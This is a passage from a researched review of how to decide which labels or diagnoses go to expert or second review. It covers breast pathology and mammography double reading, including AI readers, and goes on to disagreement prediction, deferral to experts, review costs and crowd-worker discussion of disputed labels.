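Reviewing only diagnoses of invasive cancer also did not significantly lower the error rate, which was 23.9%. Single readers misdiagnosed only 3.9% of the invasive cancers in the study, so reviewers had little to correct. Most US pathology laboratories with a second-opinion policy require this check, and Elmore and colleagues add that it may still be worth having, given how much treatment depends on the diagnosis.

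The pathologists' own doubts were again a better guide. They wanted a second opinion on 35% of readings, and in 71% of those cases their laboratory's policy would not have required one. Getting a second opinion whenever the first reader wanted one or policy required one lowered the error rate to 19.2%, close to the result of reviewing every sample. Second opinions improved accuracy even on samples that the first reader had found easy, though by less. The error rate was lowest, at 14.3%, when pathologists who read at least ten breast biopsies a week gave both the first and later opinions.

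*Second opinion strategies in breast pathology* (2018) used these readings to project the effects of nine policies across the United States in the year after a biopsy. Most samples in ordinary practice are easier, so 92.2% of diagnoses would match the reference without second opinions. Reviewing every biopsy would raise this to 95.1% and reduce under-treatment to 2.6%, the lowest level under any policy. Reviewing only biopsies initially diagnosed as atypia, DCIS or invasive cancer would reduce over-treatment the most, from 4.7% to 1.8%. It would also be the cheapest policy, reducing the year's care costs by about 2%, from $6.049 billion to $5.907 billion.

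Like the melanoma rules, the cheapest policy misses cancers that the first reader called benign, because nobody rechecks them. The one-year horizon probably also makes the policy look better than it is, because the savings from avoiding needless surgery appear within the year, while the cost of a missed cancer may come much later.

### Two readers for every mammogram

Double reading by two radiologists is the standard protocol in most organised European screening programmes, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (2026). When the two disagree about a mammogram, some programmes hold a consensus meeting, where radiologists discuss the images, and others use arbitration, where a third reader decides. The programme then either recalls the woman for further tests or treats her result as normal.

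Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, studied 487,118 women screened in Norway. Two radiologists independently scored each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (highly suspicious). If either gave a score of 2 or more, the mammogram went to a consensus discussion, and a third radiologist joined if the two could not agree.

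For 7.4% of women, one of the two radiologists saw something suspicious and the other did not. Reviewers dismissed 75.4% of these cases and recalled the remaining 8,810 women, 697 of whom had cancer. These 697 women accounted for 23% of the cancers that screening found. Recalling only women whom both radiologists flagged would have missed these cancers, while recalling every woman whom either flagged would have raised the recall rate from 4.1% to 10.3%.

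Disagreement is much rarer in some other programmes. Radiologists at a Dublin centre disagreed on 1.3% of 187,333 screenings, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Does double reading mammography make sense?*. Panels of three to five colleagues recalled 40% of the women whose screenings were disputed. *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration* (Robinson and Johnston, 2024) counted 815 disputed cases over two years in Northern Ireland. Consensus meetings recalled 312 of the women, and 40 had cancer.

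*Arbitration cancers* (Garnett, 2011) audited a service around Coventry that used a third reader instead of a meeting. The third readers recalled 27% of 5,635 disputed cases and found 128 cancers, only 3.6% of the service's total. Programmes also differ in how readily a radiologist flags a mammogram in the first place, so the contrast with Norway's 23% does not show that meetings work better than third readers.

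Breast screening programmes also differ in whether the second radiologist can see the first one's verdict. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, a 2021 UK study, suggests that second readers who can see it copy some of the first reader's decisions to recall women for more tests. Those cases skip arbitration because the two readers agree, so more healthy women are recalled.

### Cancers dismissed at review

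Norwegian reviewers dismissed 27,008 cases on which the two radiologists had disagreed. Within two years, 340 of these women (1.3%) were diagnosed with breast cancer. The reviewers caught about two cancers in split cases for every one later diagnosed in a woman they had dismissed. Not all of these later cancers were necessarily mistakes, since some tumours may have been new or in a different place from the suspicious spot. But the odds of an interval cancer, one that appears between screenings, were 2.4 times as high for women dismissed at consensus as for women whom both radiologists had scored as normal.

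Even so, wrong dismissals explain only a minority of interval cancers. Of the 911 in the study, 117 were in women dismissed at consensus, and 735 were in women whom both radiologists had scored as normal, so their mammograms were not discussed. Most of those 735 tumours were probably not yet visible. Martiniussen and colleagues cite reviews in which radiologists who knew about the later cancer could see it on the earlier mammogram in only 20–25% of cases.

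They suggest inviting women back after one year, instead of the usual two, when reviewers dismiss a split reading. At best, this would find one cancer for every 79 extra examinations, compared with one for every 161 in the whole programme. The actual yield would be lower because some of the 340 cancers would not have been visible after a year. The extra examinations would also add work and false alarms.

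### AI as one of the readers

Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, report on ScreenTrustCAD, a trial of 55,581 women in Stockholm. Two radiologists and an AI system read each mammogram independently. If any of the three flagged it, two radiologists discussed the case with the AI's score and markings in view. Because every flag led to a discussion, the researchers could work out what each combination of readers would have found.

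| Readers | Women discussed | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

Replacing one radiologist with the AI led to 21% more discussions, 4% fewer recalls and slightly more cancers detected. For every 100,000 women, a programme would save 100,000 readings and hold 1,562 more discussions. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a 2026 study in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), gives a time of 25 seconds for an ordinary reading and 132 seconds for an arbitration reading. At those rates, the programme would save about 690 hours of reading and spend about 115 hours on the extra discussions, counting two radiologists in each.

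Adding AI without removing a radiologist finds more cancers but creates more work. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, tried this with 15,356 women in Germany. Cases sent to the consensus meeting rose by 61%, from 1,403 to 2,264, while recalls rose from 689 to 838 and cancers found rose from 105 to 115. All nine invasive cancers that only the AI flagged were of a typically slow-growing type, so some might never have caused harm. The AI missed 13 cancers that the radiologists caught, including four of the aggressive triple-negative type. These numbers are too small to show that AI is generally worse at finding dangerous tumours.

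In the Swedish MASAI trial, an AI risk score from 1 to 10 determined how many radiologists read each mammogram. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) compared this system with standard double reading in 105,934 randomly assigned women. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, about 7% of the total, and one radiologist read nearly all the others. Readers in both groups, including those who read alone, could send difficult cases to a consensus meeting, much as the pathologists could ask for a second opinion.

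The number of readings fell by 44% with AI, and the share of cases that went to a meeting hardly changed (3.8% with AI and 3.7% without). Radiologists found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, with almost the same number of false alarms. They could see the AI's risk score as they read and its markings before they decided, so their judgments were not independent of the AI. The researchers showed them the scores in the hope that they would be more alert to high-risk cases and raise fewer false alarms on low-risk ones. The trial can't separate the effect of this help from the effect of fewer double readings.

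Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, then counted the cancers that screening had missed. There were 1.55 interval cancers (those found between screenings) per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a difference small enough to be chance. Of all the cancers found at or between screenings, screening caught 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Reducing double reading therefore did no visible harm. But the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so many of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, or perhaps never.

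### Flags that only the AI raised

Panels can also lose the benefit of a good AI reader by dismissing what it flags. Dembrower and colleagues suspect this happened in Stockholm. When only the AI had flagged a mammogram, the panel knew that two human readers had already looked at it and seen nothing, which may have made the panel more likely to dismiss the flag.

One way to test this is to subtract the published totals for different combinations of readers, which isolates the women flagged only by the AI and those flagged only by one radiologist. In both groups, one reader saw something suspicious and the other two did not.

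| Only reader to flag the mammogram | Women flagged | Recalled by the panel | Cancers found | Cancers per 100 recalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm, second radiologist | 1,030 | 160 (16%) | 8 | 5 |
| Stockholm, AI | 1,898 | 87 (5%) | 19 | 22 |
| Germany, one radiologist (average) | 416 | 134 (32%) | 5 | 4 |
| Germany, AI | 861 | 149 (17%) | 10 | 7 |

In all four rows, about 1% of the flags led to a confirmed cancer. Yet the Stockholm panels recalled women less than a third as often when the flag came from the AI rather than a colleague, and the German panels about half as often. Women recalled after an AI flag were more likely to have cancer, clearly so in Stockholm, though the German numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion. The panels may have demanded stronger evidence for an AI flag than for a colleague's. The same pattern would appear if the AI's false alarms were easier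 to recognise, in which case the panels were right to dismiss them.

Which explanation is correct depends on what happened to the women whom panels dismissed. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) offers some evidence from 50,000 women at two NHS centres with long-term follow-up. Twenty-two readers arbitrated 8,732 cases from a simulated comparison of AI and human second readers. After arbitration, AI as second reader was no worse than a human within the study's 5% margin. The arbitrators corrected many of the AI's false alarms, but they also overruled it on some women whose cancer was found at or before their next screening, so at least some of the dismissals discarded an early warning.

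The British GEMINI study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026), tried to counter this through its instructions to reviewers. When the AI flagged a woman the usual readers had cleared, two or three senior readers reviewed the areas it had marked. The researchers told them to recall women with subtle signs of possible cancer, as well as those with plainly suspicious findings.

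## Predicting which examples need an expert

Most of the triggers described so far require two or three people to label an item before anyone knows whether to escalate it. The MASAI trial avoided this by using an AI score to decide how many radiologists would read each mammogram. But that score estimated the risk of cancer, and an obvious tumour is high-risk but easy to read. A trigger for expert review should be based on how likely raters are to disagree or be wrong.

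### Predicting disagreement from a photograph

In *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018) trained models to pick out retinal photographs that doctors would grade differently on the five-grade scale for diabetic retinopathy. Most photographs had one to three grades from individual doctors, and on more than 20% of them the doctors disagreed about whether the patient needed a referral.

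One of the researchers' measures of disagreement was the probability that two random draws from a photograph's grades would differ:

U = 1 − Σ p²

Here p is the share of doctors who chose each grade. The result is 0 when all the doctors agree, and 1 − (4/9 + 1/9), or about 0.44, when they split 2–1.

A developer can predict U by training a classifier to estimate how doctors' grades will be distributed, such as 70% mild and 30% moderate, and then calculating U from that estimate. Raghu and colleagues compared this with a direct method, in which a model is trained to predict from the photograph whether disagreement will be high, without predicting grades.

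The methods can give different answers because doctors may know things the photograph does not show, such as the patient's medical history. Suppose equal numbers of patients with long-standing and recent diabetes have photographs that look the same. Doctors who know the history grade every long-standing case as moderate and every recent case as mild. They never disagree, so U is 0 for every patient. A classifier that receives only the photographs will correctly estimate that half the grades are mild and half are moderate, which gives U = 0.5. A model that predicts disagreement directly is trained only on zeros, so it predicts 0.

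The classifier method counts differences between patients as disagreement about each patient. Raghu and colleagues prove that it overestimates disagreement whenever the hidden information affects the grades. The proof holds for any concave measure, meaning that mixing two sets of grades never gives a score below the average of their separate scores. For U, the overestimate is the variance in each grade's share among patients who look alike, summed over the grades. In the example, that variance is 0.25 for mild and 0.25 for moderate, which accounts for the whole 0.5.

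A trigger can still work if every score is too high by the same amount, because the same photographs will still rank highest. Problems arise when the overestimate varies from item to item, as in the researchers' toy example. Each item is a number drawn from one of two bell curves, centred on −1 and 1, and raters must say which curve it came from. They can be almost sure about −3 or 3 but can only guess about 0. The model receives the number without its sign, so a classifier estimates 50–50 for every item and cannot rank them by difficulty. A model trained on the raters' disagreement can still learn that numbers near 0 are hardest.

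On real photographs the direct method also did better, by a smaller margin. The table gives AUCs as percentages.

| What the model had to predict | Best classifier method | Best direct method |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors choose different grades | 76.6% | 78.1% |
| Doctors' grades are far apart | 70.6% | 74.8% |
| The majority grade differs from the consensus | 79.0% | 81.0% |
| The same, where the majority saw no disease | 81.3% | 84.6% |

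The last two rows come from a separate set of photographs. Each photograph typically had more than ten individual grades, plus a consensus grade that three doctors had reached through discussion. These rows matter most for escalation because they test whether the model can find photographs that most doctors graded wrong, including some where the doctors may have made the same mistake.

The researchers also ranked the photographs by how far the individual grades were from the consensus. The best direct model's ranking had a correlation of 0.68 with the true ranking. Rankings based on four doctors' grades had a correlation of 0.64, and those based on five had 0.68, even though both were calculated using the consensus grade. The model was therefore about as useful as five doctors' grades for deciding which photographs to review first.

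The model still needs to learn from some photographs that have several grades each. Raghu and colleagues had too few of these to train a large network, so they trained a small one on the internal features of an existing grading model.

Hidden information may not fully explain the direct method's advantage. In another experiment, the researchers blurred pictures of house numbers and gave the blurrier ones less reliable labels. The model received everything that determined the labels, yet the direct method scored 88.0% and the classifier method 75.8%. Learning to detect blur may be easier than learning to read a blurred number.

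### Disagreement about text

Predicting disagreement seems to be harder with text. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, tried it on three collections of comments that people had rated for offensiveness, hatefulness or toxicity. Predicted and actual disagreement correlated at about 0.3 to 0.45. Predicting disagreement directly worked about as well as predicting the ratings and calculating their spread. The two methods might have performed similarly because the raters had little information about a comment that the model lacked. The model did lack information about the raters, such as their politics and experience.

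On the toxicity data, the models scored an F1 of 0.92 at predicting whether raters would differ at all. A rule that always predicted disagreement would score the same, because raters differed on about 85% of the comments.

The models did worst on the most polarised comments. Zhang and Çöltekin measured polarisation on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that half the raters chose the low end and half chose the high end. When the true value was close to 1, the models predicted about 0.4. A project that escalated only comments with high predicted scores could miss the ones that divide people most sharply.

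*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) tested whether six general features of a text, including its length and surface defects such as typing errors, were associated with disagreement among human raters. Only length had a significant association, with raters disagreeing more about longer texts. The study suggests that a useful predictor would need to account for the boundaries between each task's categories.

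Disagreement is harder to predict with a small training set. Räbiger, Gezici and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting worker disagreement for more effective crowd labeling*, trained a predictor on 500 tweets about a US presidential debate. Its AUC was 0.55, barely above chance. They then collected labels for 3,000 more tweets, split equally between low, medium and high predicted disagreement. Crowd workers disagreed on around 30% of the tweets in each group. Adding these tweets to the training set raised the AUC only to 0.61.

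### Choosing the next label

The wider field of active learning studies how to choose the examples whose labels would improve a model most. *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) describes an early method that uses disagreement among models rather than among people. The developer trains several models on the same labelled examples, choosing each at random from all the models that fit those examples perfectly. The developer then finds an unlabelled example that half the models would label positive and half negative. A teacher supplies the correct label, the developer retrains the models with it, and the process repeats.

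Seung and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a game in which a player locates a hidden number between 0 and 1 by asking whether it is above or below other numbers. If the player picks those numbers at random, most soon fall outside the range still in doubt and don't narrow it. After ten random questions, the remaining range is on average about one sixth of the original. Ten questions that each halve the range reduce it to 1/1,024. A large committee comes close to halving the range each time, because its members' guesses are scattered across it and a question that splits them evenly falls near the middle. Freund, Seung and colleagues (1992), in *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee*, showed that even a committee of two makes errors fall exponentially, provided each question yields at least some fixed amount of information.

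Seung and colleagues assumed that the teacher is always right and that the models can learn the rule perfectly. Real raters make mistakes, and a committee of models may keep disagreeing on an item that has no clear answer. The method also never selects an item that all the models get wrong in the same way.

*Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) compares paying for a new example with paying for another label on an old one when raters make mistakes. In a simulation with data on mushrooms, relabelling was better when the project had 100 examples and labels were right 60% of the time, while new examples were better when it had 50 examples and labels were right 80% of the time.

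Sheng and colleagues found that relabeling the items with the highest vote entropy eventually did worse than giving every item the same number of labels. An item with 600 positive votes and 400 negative ones has almost the highest possible entropy, so it keeps getting new labels even though the majority is almost certainly right. An item with three matching votes has no entropy, so it is never relabeled, even though three matching votes are wrong 23% of the time if each rater is right 60% of the time.

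Their alternative is to estimate the probability that the majority label is wrong. The method starts by treating every possible share of positive votes as equally likely, then uses the actual votes to calculate the probability that the true share lies on the opposite side of one half from the majority. This probability is 31% for a 2–1 vote, 6% for a 3–0 vote and almost 0 for a 600–400 vote. A project that reviews items from the highest probability to the lowest will leave the 600–400 item alone and eventually return to some of the unanimous ones.

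The researchers also measured how unsure a set of ten models was about each item, because similar examples can expose a doubtful label. They compared four ways of choosing which items to relabel on 12 datasets, with simulated labels that were right 60% of the time. Classifiers trained on the results had an average accuracy of 73.7% when every item got the same number of labels, 76.4% when the researchers chose items using the votes, 78.8% using the models' uncertainty, and 79.5% using both. But the simulated errors were independent and every item was equally difficult, so extra votes would probably help less with real raters. Hettiachchi, Kostakos and Goncalves (2021) report in *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* that few of the many methods for improving crowdsourced data have been widely adopted on commercial platforms.

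### Choosing between a cheap rater and an expert

A hospital might use a medical resident to label images cheaply or a physician to label them more accurately. *Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2015) presents a method for predicting where the resident's label would differ from the physician's.

The method tracks every classifier that is still plausible given the labels so far. If they all agree on an image, it uses their label without asking anyone. For a sample of the remaining images, it gets labels from both the physician and the resident, and uses them to train a "difference classifier" that predicts where the two will differ. The physician then labels the images where this classifier predicts a difference, and the resident labels the others. The method repeats these steps, aiming to halve the error each time.

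A false alarm from the difference classifier wastes one physician's label, but a missed difference puts a wrong label into the training set. If the classifier keeps missing the same kind of image, more data will not correct the bias. Zhang and Chaudhuri therefore set a strict limit on missed differences and, within that limit, send as few images as possible to the physician. The method saves money if the resident and the physician agree on a fair share of the images near the boundary between the classes, but in the worst case it saves nothing.

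This is a better target than disagreement among residents, because a difference classifier can also learn to spot errors that all the residents share. The drawback is that the physician must label some images that the residents found easy. Chen (2022), in *Improved Adaptive Algorithm for Scalable Active Learning with Weak Labeler*, objects to the method's strong assumption that a suitable difference classifier exists among the models being considered. Chen proposes an algorithm that does not need such a classifier and can work without knowing the cheap rater's accuracy in advance.

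The cheaper rater is sometimes a model rather than a person. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) train a classifier with one extra output, "defer", which passes the item to an expert. If we ignore the price of the expert's time, the best rule is to defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier. For example, a classifier with a 55% chance of being right should keep an item if the expert has a 50% chance.

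Training the classifier and the deferral rule together lets the classifier concentrate on what the expert does badly. In one experiment, a simulated expert identified five of ten kinds of object perfectly and guessed at the rest. With 2,000 training images, the combined system was right 70.1% of the time, compared with 62.3% when separate models estimated the classifier's and the expert's reliability. A more realistic test simulated an ordinary human rater, who was right 95.2% of the time. The classifier and rater together were right 96.3% of the time, but the rater still had to label almost half the images.

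Deferral can also make a system less fair. Mozannar and Sontag compared how often a system wrongly flagged tweets as offensive or hateful in African-American English and in other tweets. The gap in false-positive rates was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated expert who was equally accurate on both groups. When the separate-models method decided which tweets to defer to the expert, the gap rose to 0.449, roughly double that of the classifier alone. A project therefore needs to check the whole pipeline for bias, including how it chooses items for review.

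### The price of a review

Review is worth paying for when the expected fall in error, multiplied by the cost of an error, is greater than the price of the review. If the current label is wrong with probability p, the expert is wrong with probability e, an error costs C and a review costs R, the rule is

(p − e) × C > R

Suppose an error costs $50, a review costs $4 and the expert is wrong 5% of the time. If a label has a 30% chance of being wrong, review saves an expected 0.25 × $50, or $12.50, which is more than it costs. At a 10% chance, it saves only $2.50, which is less than it costs. The break-even point is 13%. A trigger therefore needs an estimate of the error rate as well as a ranking, because a ranking alone does not show when to stop sending labels to review.

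The cost of a review also depends on how busy the expert is. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that can answer a question itself or queue it for human experts. Each new item in the queue may delay later ones, so the paper's rule adds the expected cost of that delay to the expert's fee. In the example above, if a long queue added $6 to the cost of each review, the break-even point would rise from 13% to 25%, and a label with a 20% chance of being wrong would no longer merit review. Saketos and colleagues tested their algorithm on mathematical and medical questions and found that accounting for the queue was essential when experts could not keep up.

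Training a system to defer to experts also costs money, because the training requires expert answers. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) reports that a system can learn to defer well from substantially fewer of them.

### Disputed tweets as training data

The cost rule concerns whether a label is right, but a developer who wants a better classifier also needs to know whether the item is worth training on. Räbiger and colleagues argue that disputed tweets often aren't worth training on. They counted a tweet as disputed if no label won more than half the votes, and trained classifiers to predict whether tweets were positive, negative, neutral or irrelevant. When they gradually replaced up to half of a set of undisputed tweets with disputed ones, the classifier's AUC fell by up to 8%.

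In the group with high predicted disagreement, doubling the votes per tweet from four to eight reduced the share of disputed tweets only from 33% to 28%. Classifiers trained on the majority labels did not improve, with an average AUC of 0.58 with four votes and 0.57 with eight. In one experiment with only 174 tweets, unlike in the other experiments, the classifier improved slightly as the share of disputed tweets rose. The researchers attribute this to the small sample, and a simpler version of the classifier got worse.

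A bigger problem with the main experiment is that adding disputed tweets made the test harder along with the training set. The researchers used cross-validation, which repeatedly sets aside part of a dataset for testing and trains on the rest, so disputed tweets went into both. Some of the fall in AUC may only mean that disputed labels are hard to predict. The researchers would have to test every classifier on the same tweets to find out whether disputed tweets harm training.

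There is still good reason to expect the hardest items to be poor training examples. If raters are evenly split, the majority label is close to random, and a flexible model may memorise it. An item may also lack the information needed to choose a label. The writer of one tweet in the study asked whether a hot dog is a sandwich and said they could not take either candidate seriously until the moderator raised this. The text does not show how serious the writer was.

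Discarding every disputed tweet would also throw away useful data. Two of the researchers read all 3,500 tweets and looked for reasons people might disagree, such as mixed sentiment or missing background. They found none in 327 of the 1,106 disputed tweets, so careless voting may have caused many of those disputes. An expert could label such tweets easily. The researchers also judged 295 of the 2,394 undisputed tweets ambiguous, and removing only disputed tweets would leave these in the data.

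### Checking labels that nobody disputes

A set of examples chosen for difficulty doesn't represent ordinary data. Suppose a trigger marks 2,000 of 10,000 chatbot answers as hard. Half of those are harmful, compared with 5% of the other 8,000, so the overall rate is 14%. If the project sends 800 hard answers and 200 easy ones to experts, 41% of the reviewed set will be harmful. A classifier trained on that set would tend to overestimate harm in everyday use, and its accuracy on the set would be a poor predictor of its accuracy elsewhere.

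The project can correct for this by weighting each reviewed answer by the inverse of its chance of selection. Experts reviewed 40% of the hard answers and 2.5% of the easy ones, so each reviewed hard answer gets a weight of 2.5 and each easy one a weight of 40. The weighted rate is again 14%. But only ten of the reviewed easy answers were harmful, and they count as 400 in the estimate. Finding three more by chance would raise it by 1.2 percentage points. Weighting could not have corrected the result if experts had reviewed no easy answers, so a project should send experts some randomly chosen items from the start.

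Checking random items also reveals mistakes that the trigger misses. Saketos and colleagues point out that when their system accepts a language model's answer, it gets no feedback on whether the answer was right. If it comes to overestimate the accuracy of high-confidence answers, it will stop sending them to experts and lose the evidence that would correct the estimate. Their algorithm therefore starts with a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy at each confidence level and revises it as experts' answers come in. This works if the model's accuracy stays the same. If a developer replaces the model or users start asking different questions, only continued checks of accepted answers would reveal a drop in accuracy.

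A random audit does the same for labels on which all raters agree. Because it shows where the errors are, it can be worthwhile even when it fails the cost rule. In the earlier example with trap items, 8.3% of the unanimous labels were wrong. With the prices used above and an expert who errs 5% of the time, reviewing one of them at random would save about $1.70 and cost $4. But if the audit shows that most of the errors concern advice on stopping medicines, the project can send all such answers to a pharmacist, including those that every rater called safe.

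Even a small audit can be useful. If an expert checks 300 random unanimous labels and finds no errors, the project can be about 95% confident that the expert would reject fewer than 1% of all its unanimous labels.

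## Crowd workers who argue over split votes

Crowd workers label data for small payments on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, usually without contacting one another. The retina specialists who discussed photographs until they agreed were trained colleagues, and their time was expensive. Between 2016 and 2018, four research teams tested whether anonymous workers could also settle disagreements by giving reasons.

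*MicroTalk* (Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues, 2016) showed each worker one written argument for the opposite answer. *Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) put two workers who disagreed into a live chat. *Revolt* (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017) had workers explain and group the ambiguous items and left the decision to the requester, the person or company that ordered the labels. *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) used a three-person chat whose members could declare an item irresolvable.

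| System | What workers see after a disagreement | What they do | Who sets the final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroTalk | One stored argument for the other answer | Keep or change their answer | A statistical model that combines the answers |
| Cicero | A partner who chose differently | Exchange messages until one of them ends the chat | Each worker, with the option of combining answers later |
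| Revolt | Other workers' explanations | Sort disputed items into named groups | The requester, one group at a time |
| 2018 group chat | Two other workers' votes, comments and highlighted evidence | Comment in two rounds, then vote privately | Each worker |

### One opposing argument

MicroTalk, Cicero and the 2018 study used a task in which workers read a sentence and say whether it shows that a person lived in a place. Under the official rules, a national politician counts as living in the country, but a city official does not count as living in the city, and workers may not rely on outside knowledge. One test sentence mentioned the United States, Bush and "his secretary of state". One worker argued that Bush must be the president, so the rule about national officials applied. Another objected that this Bush might lead the other country in the negotiations.

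In MicroTalk, the first worker to label a sentence also writes a reason. Later workers who choose the other answer read that reason and may switch. The first dissenter writes a reason too, and the system stores it for later workers unless the dissenter switches.

Drapeau and colleagues first tested a simpler version, in which every worker wrote a reason for every answer and then read an opposing argument. These 116 workers were right 71% of the time, compared with 59% for 51 workers who only answered. But they were already right 66% of the time before they read any opposing argument, so more than half of the gain seems to have come from having to write a reason, which a worker can do alone.

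In an early prototype, bad arguments moved almost as many workers away from right answers as good arguments moved towards them. The researchers later wrote some better arguments themselves, and workers who read these changed their answer 46% of the time, compared with 20% for arguments by other workers. The share of changes that led to the right answer was about the same for both kinds of argument.

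The team therefore looked for workers who could judge an argument. They used a formula based on word and sentence length to score the complexity of the reasons workers gave on five practice questions, and kept those who scored above the median on at least four. These workers' accuracy rose from 63% to 78% after they read opposing arguments. With this filter, the full system reached 84% accuracy on 20 difficult sentences, compared with 58% for a majority vote and 64% for a statistical model on the same budget. Extra votes hardly helped because most workers misread the same sentences, so the accuracy of simple voting levelled off after three or four workers and never passed 65%.

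The comparison favors MicroTalk in two ways. The budget covered the five-cent tasks but apparently not the cost of recruiting and screening workers whom the filter removed. Without the filter, MicroTalk only matched simple voting at a budget of $0.30 a question, enough for six votes. More seriously, the researchers drew all 20 test sentences from those where the right answer was yes, so anything that made workers more likely to say yes would have raised the score.

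### Arguing in pairs

Someone reading a stored argument cannot get a reply to their own reasoning. Chen and colleagues' system, Cicero, pairs workers who gave different answers and lets them question each other. Before the chats, workers learned five rules with short names they could cite, and practised choosing the best of several justifications.

The 38 workers who discussed their answers improved by 16.7 percentage points on average, compared with 6.8 points for the 12 who used the team's own version of MicroTalk. When the researchers read the chats, they attributed 79% of changed answers to a convincing argument and 18% to a worker learning a rule. However, at least 20 of the 23 sentences came from the MicroTalk set, so nearly all the correct answers were again yes. The pairs may have reasoned better, or the workers who said yes may have been more persuasive. The readability filter made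 little difference in Cicero, and it no longer predicted workers' initial accuracy after the researchers improved the training.

Cicero's second task was a word game based on *Codenames*. In a practice question, the worker had to choose which of "business", "card" and "knot" related to "suit" or "tie" but not to "corporation" or "speed". "Business" is too close to "corporation", and a knot is a unit of speed, which leaves "card". The real questions had seven to ten candidate words. Twelve workers each answered seven of them, and their accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8%, or one wrong answer out of 84.

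The game is close to ideal for discussion. The researchers had checked that each question had one best answer and that testers accepted the arguments against every other word, so a worker who found that answer could show the others why it was right. Few disputes about offensive comments or medical advice have an answer that can be shown to be right in this way. The study also had no comparison group for the game, so some workers might have corrected themselves on a second look even without discussion.

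### Leaving the decision to the requester

Revolt addresses disagreements that come from an incomplete definition. For example, if a requester asks for images of cats, workers may split over tigers and cartoon cats, and they can't find out what the requester wanted by arguing with each other. In Revolt, workers explain their votes on the disputed images, read one another's explanations and sort the images into groups, such as "big cats" and "drawings". The requester then decides whether each group counts as cats, and can use the groups when writing a codebook.

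Chang and colleagues found that this produced high-quality labels without detailed written guidelines, although the crowd work cost more than ordinary labelling with guidelines. Part of that cost pays for flexibility, because a requester who later decides to include tigers can relabel the whole group without paying for new votes. Revolt was also more accurate and cheaper when workers saw each other's explanations than when they worked alone.

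### Three workers and a way out

Schaekermann and colleagues wanted to know which disputes workers could resolve. They recruited 316 workers for two tasks. One was the question about people and places, extended to include where people died. In the other, workers decided whether Amazon product reviews were sarcastic, using 40 reviews on which earlier raters had split 3–2.

Each worker first labelled ten items alone, highlighting evidence and saying whether others would agree. An hour later, the system formed groups of three with exactly one dissenter per item. Members used invented names and had to post at least one comment on each dispute. After another hour they returned, posted again, and chose a final label or "irresolvable". They could not see one another's final choices until everyone had voted, which made it harder to answer strategically.

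The study used two control groups to separate the effect of discussing labels from that of reconsidering them. In one, 24 workers reconsidered their labels without learning how others had voted. In the other, 26 workers saw the votes but had no discussion. The researchers compared individual workers' F1 scores on 25 sentences about people and places, for which the correct labels were known. Workers who discussed their labels scored significantly higher than both control groups and higher than the first, independent labels. The researchers detected no differences among the other three conditions. Neither reconsidering labels nor knowing who disagreed seems to explain the improvement, though the control groups were too small to rule out a modest effect.

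Labels changed to "irresolvable" did not count towards the scores, which could have favoured the discussion group if its members gave up on the hardest sentences. This probably had little effect, because Khadar, Runningen and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd*, found such changes in only about 3% of labels when they reanalysed the data. They also found that just 48.9% of the final labels were right on 21 sentences with known answers. The 48.9% figure gives extra weight to the most ambiguous sentences, which far more groups discussed, but discussion still clearly left many labels wrong.

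To study which disputes ended in agreement, the team had up to 16 groups discuss each of the ten most ambiguous items in each task. A dispute counted as resolved only if every member chose the same label and nobody chose "irresolvable". Workers also reported why they thought they had disagreed. Disputes were less likely to be resolved when workers blamed a subjective case, a fuzzy definition or contradictory evidence in the text. According to the researchers' statistical model, the odds of resolution were about 88% lower when everyone in a group called the case subjective than when nobody did, and about 77% lower for each of the other two causes.

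This fits the idea that discussion can correct a misreading but cannot supply a missing definition. One worker reported that checking the definition of "lived in" settled the dispute, while another thought a sarcasm dispute depended on how people view sarcasm. But workers named these causes after the discussion, so a group might have called a case subjective only because it had failed to agree, which would not explain why it failed.

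Workers were poor at predicting beforehand whether others would disagree. On the sentences, their predictions were 61% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. On the sarcasm task they did no better than chance, so a project could not have relied on their predictions to decide which reviews to send to discussion.

Agreement was also less likely to be correct when workers thought the case needed more expertise. Discussion helps little when all three workers lack the same knowledge. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of labelling practices, argues for discussion among local experts in conflict zones, where it reports disagreement about hate speech as high as 71%. The 2018 results support its emphasis on experts.

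"Missing context" had the opposite effect and made a correct resolution more likely, probably because the rules barred workers from inferring anything the sentence did not state. A group that noticed missing information therefore already knew the answer.

### Reasons or dominance

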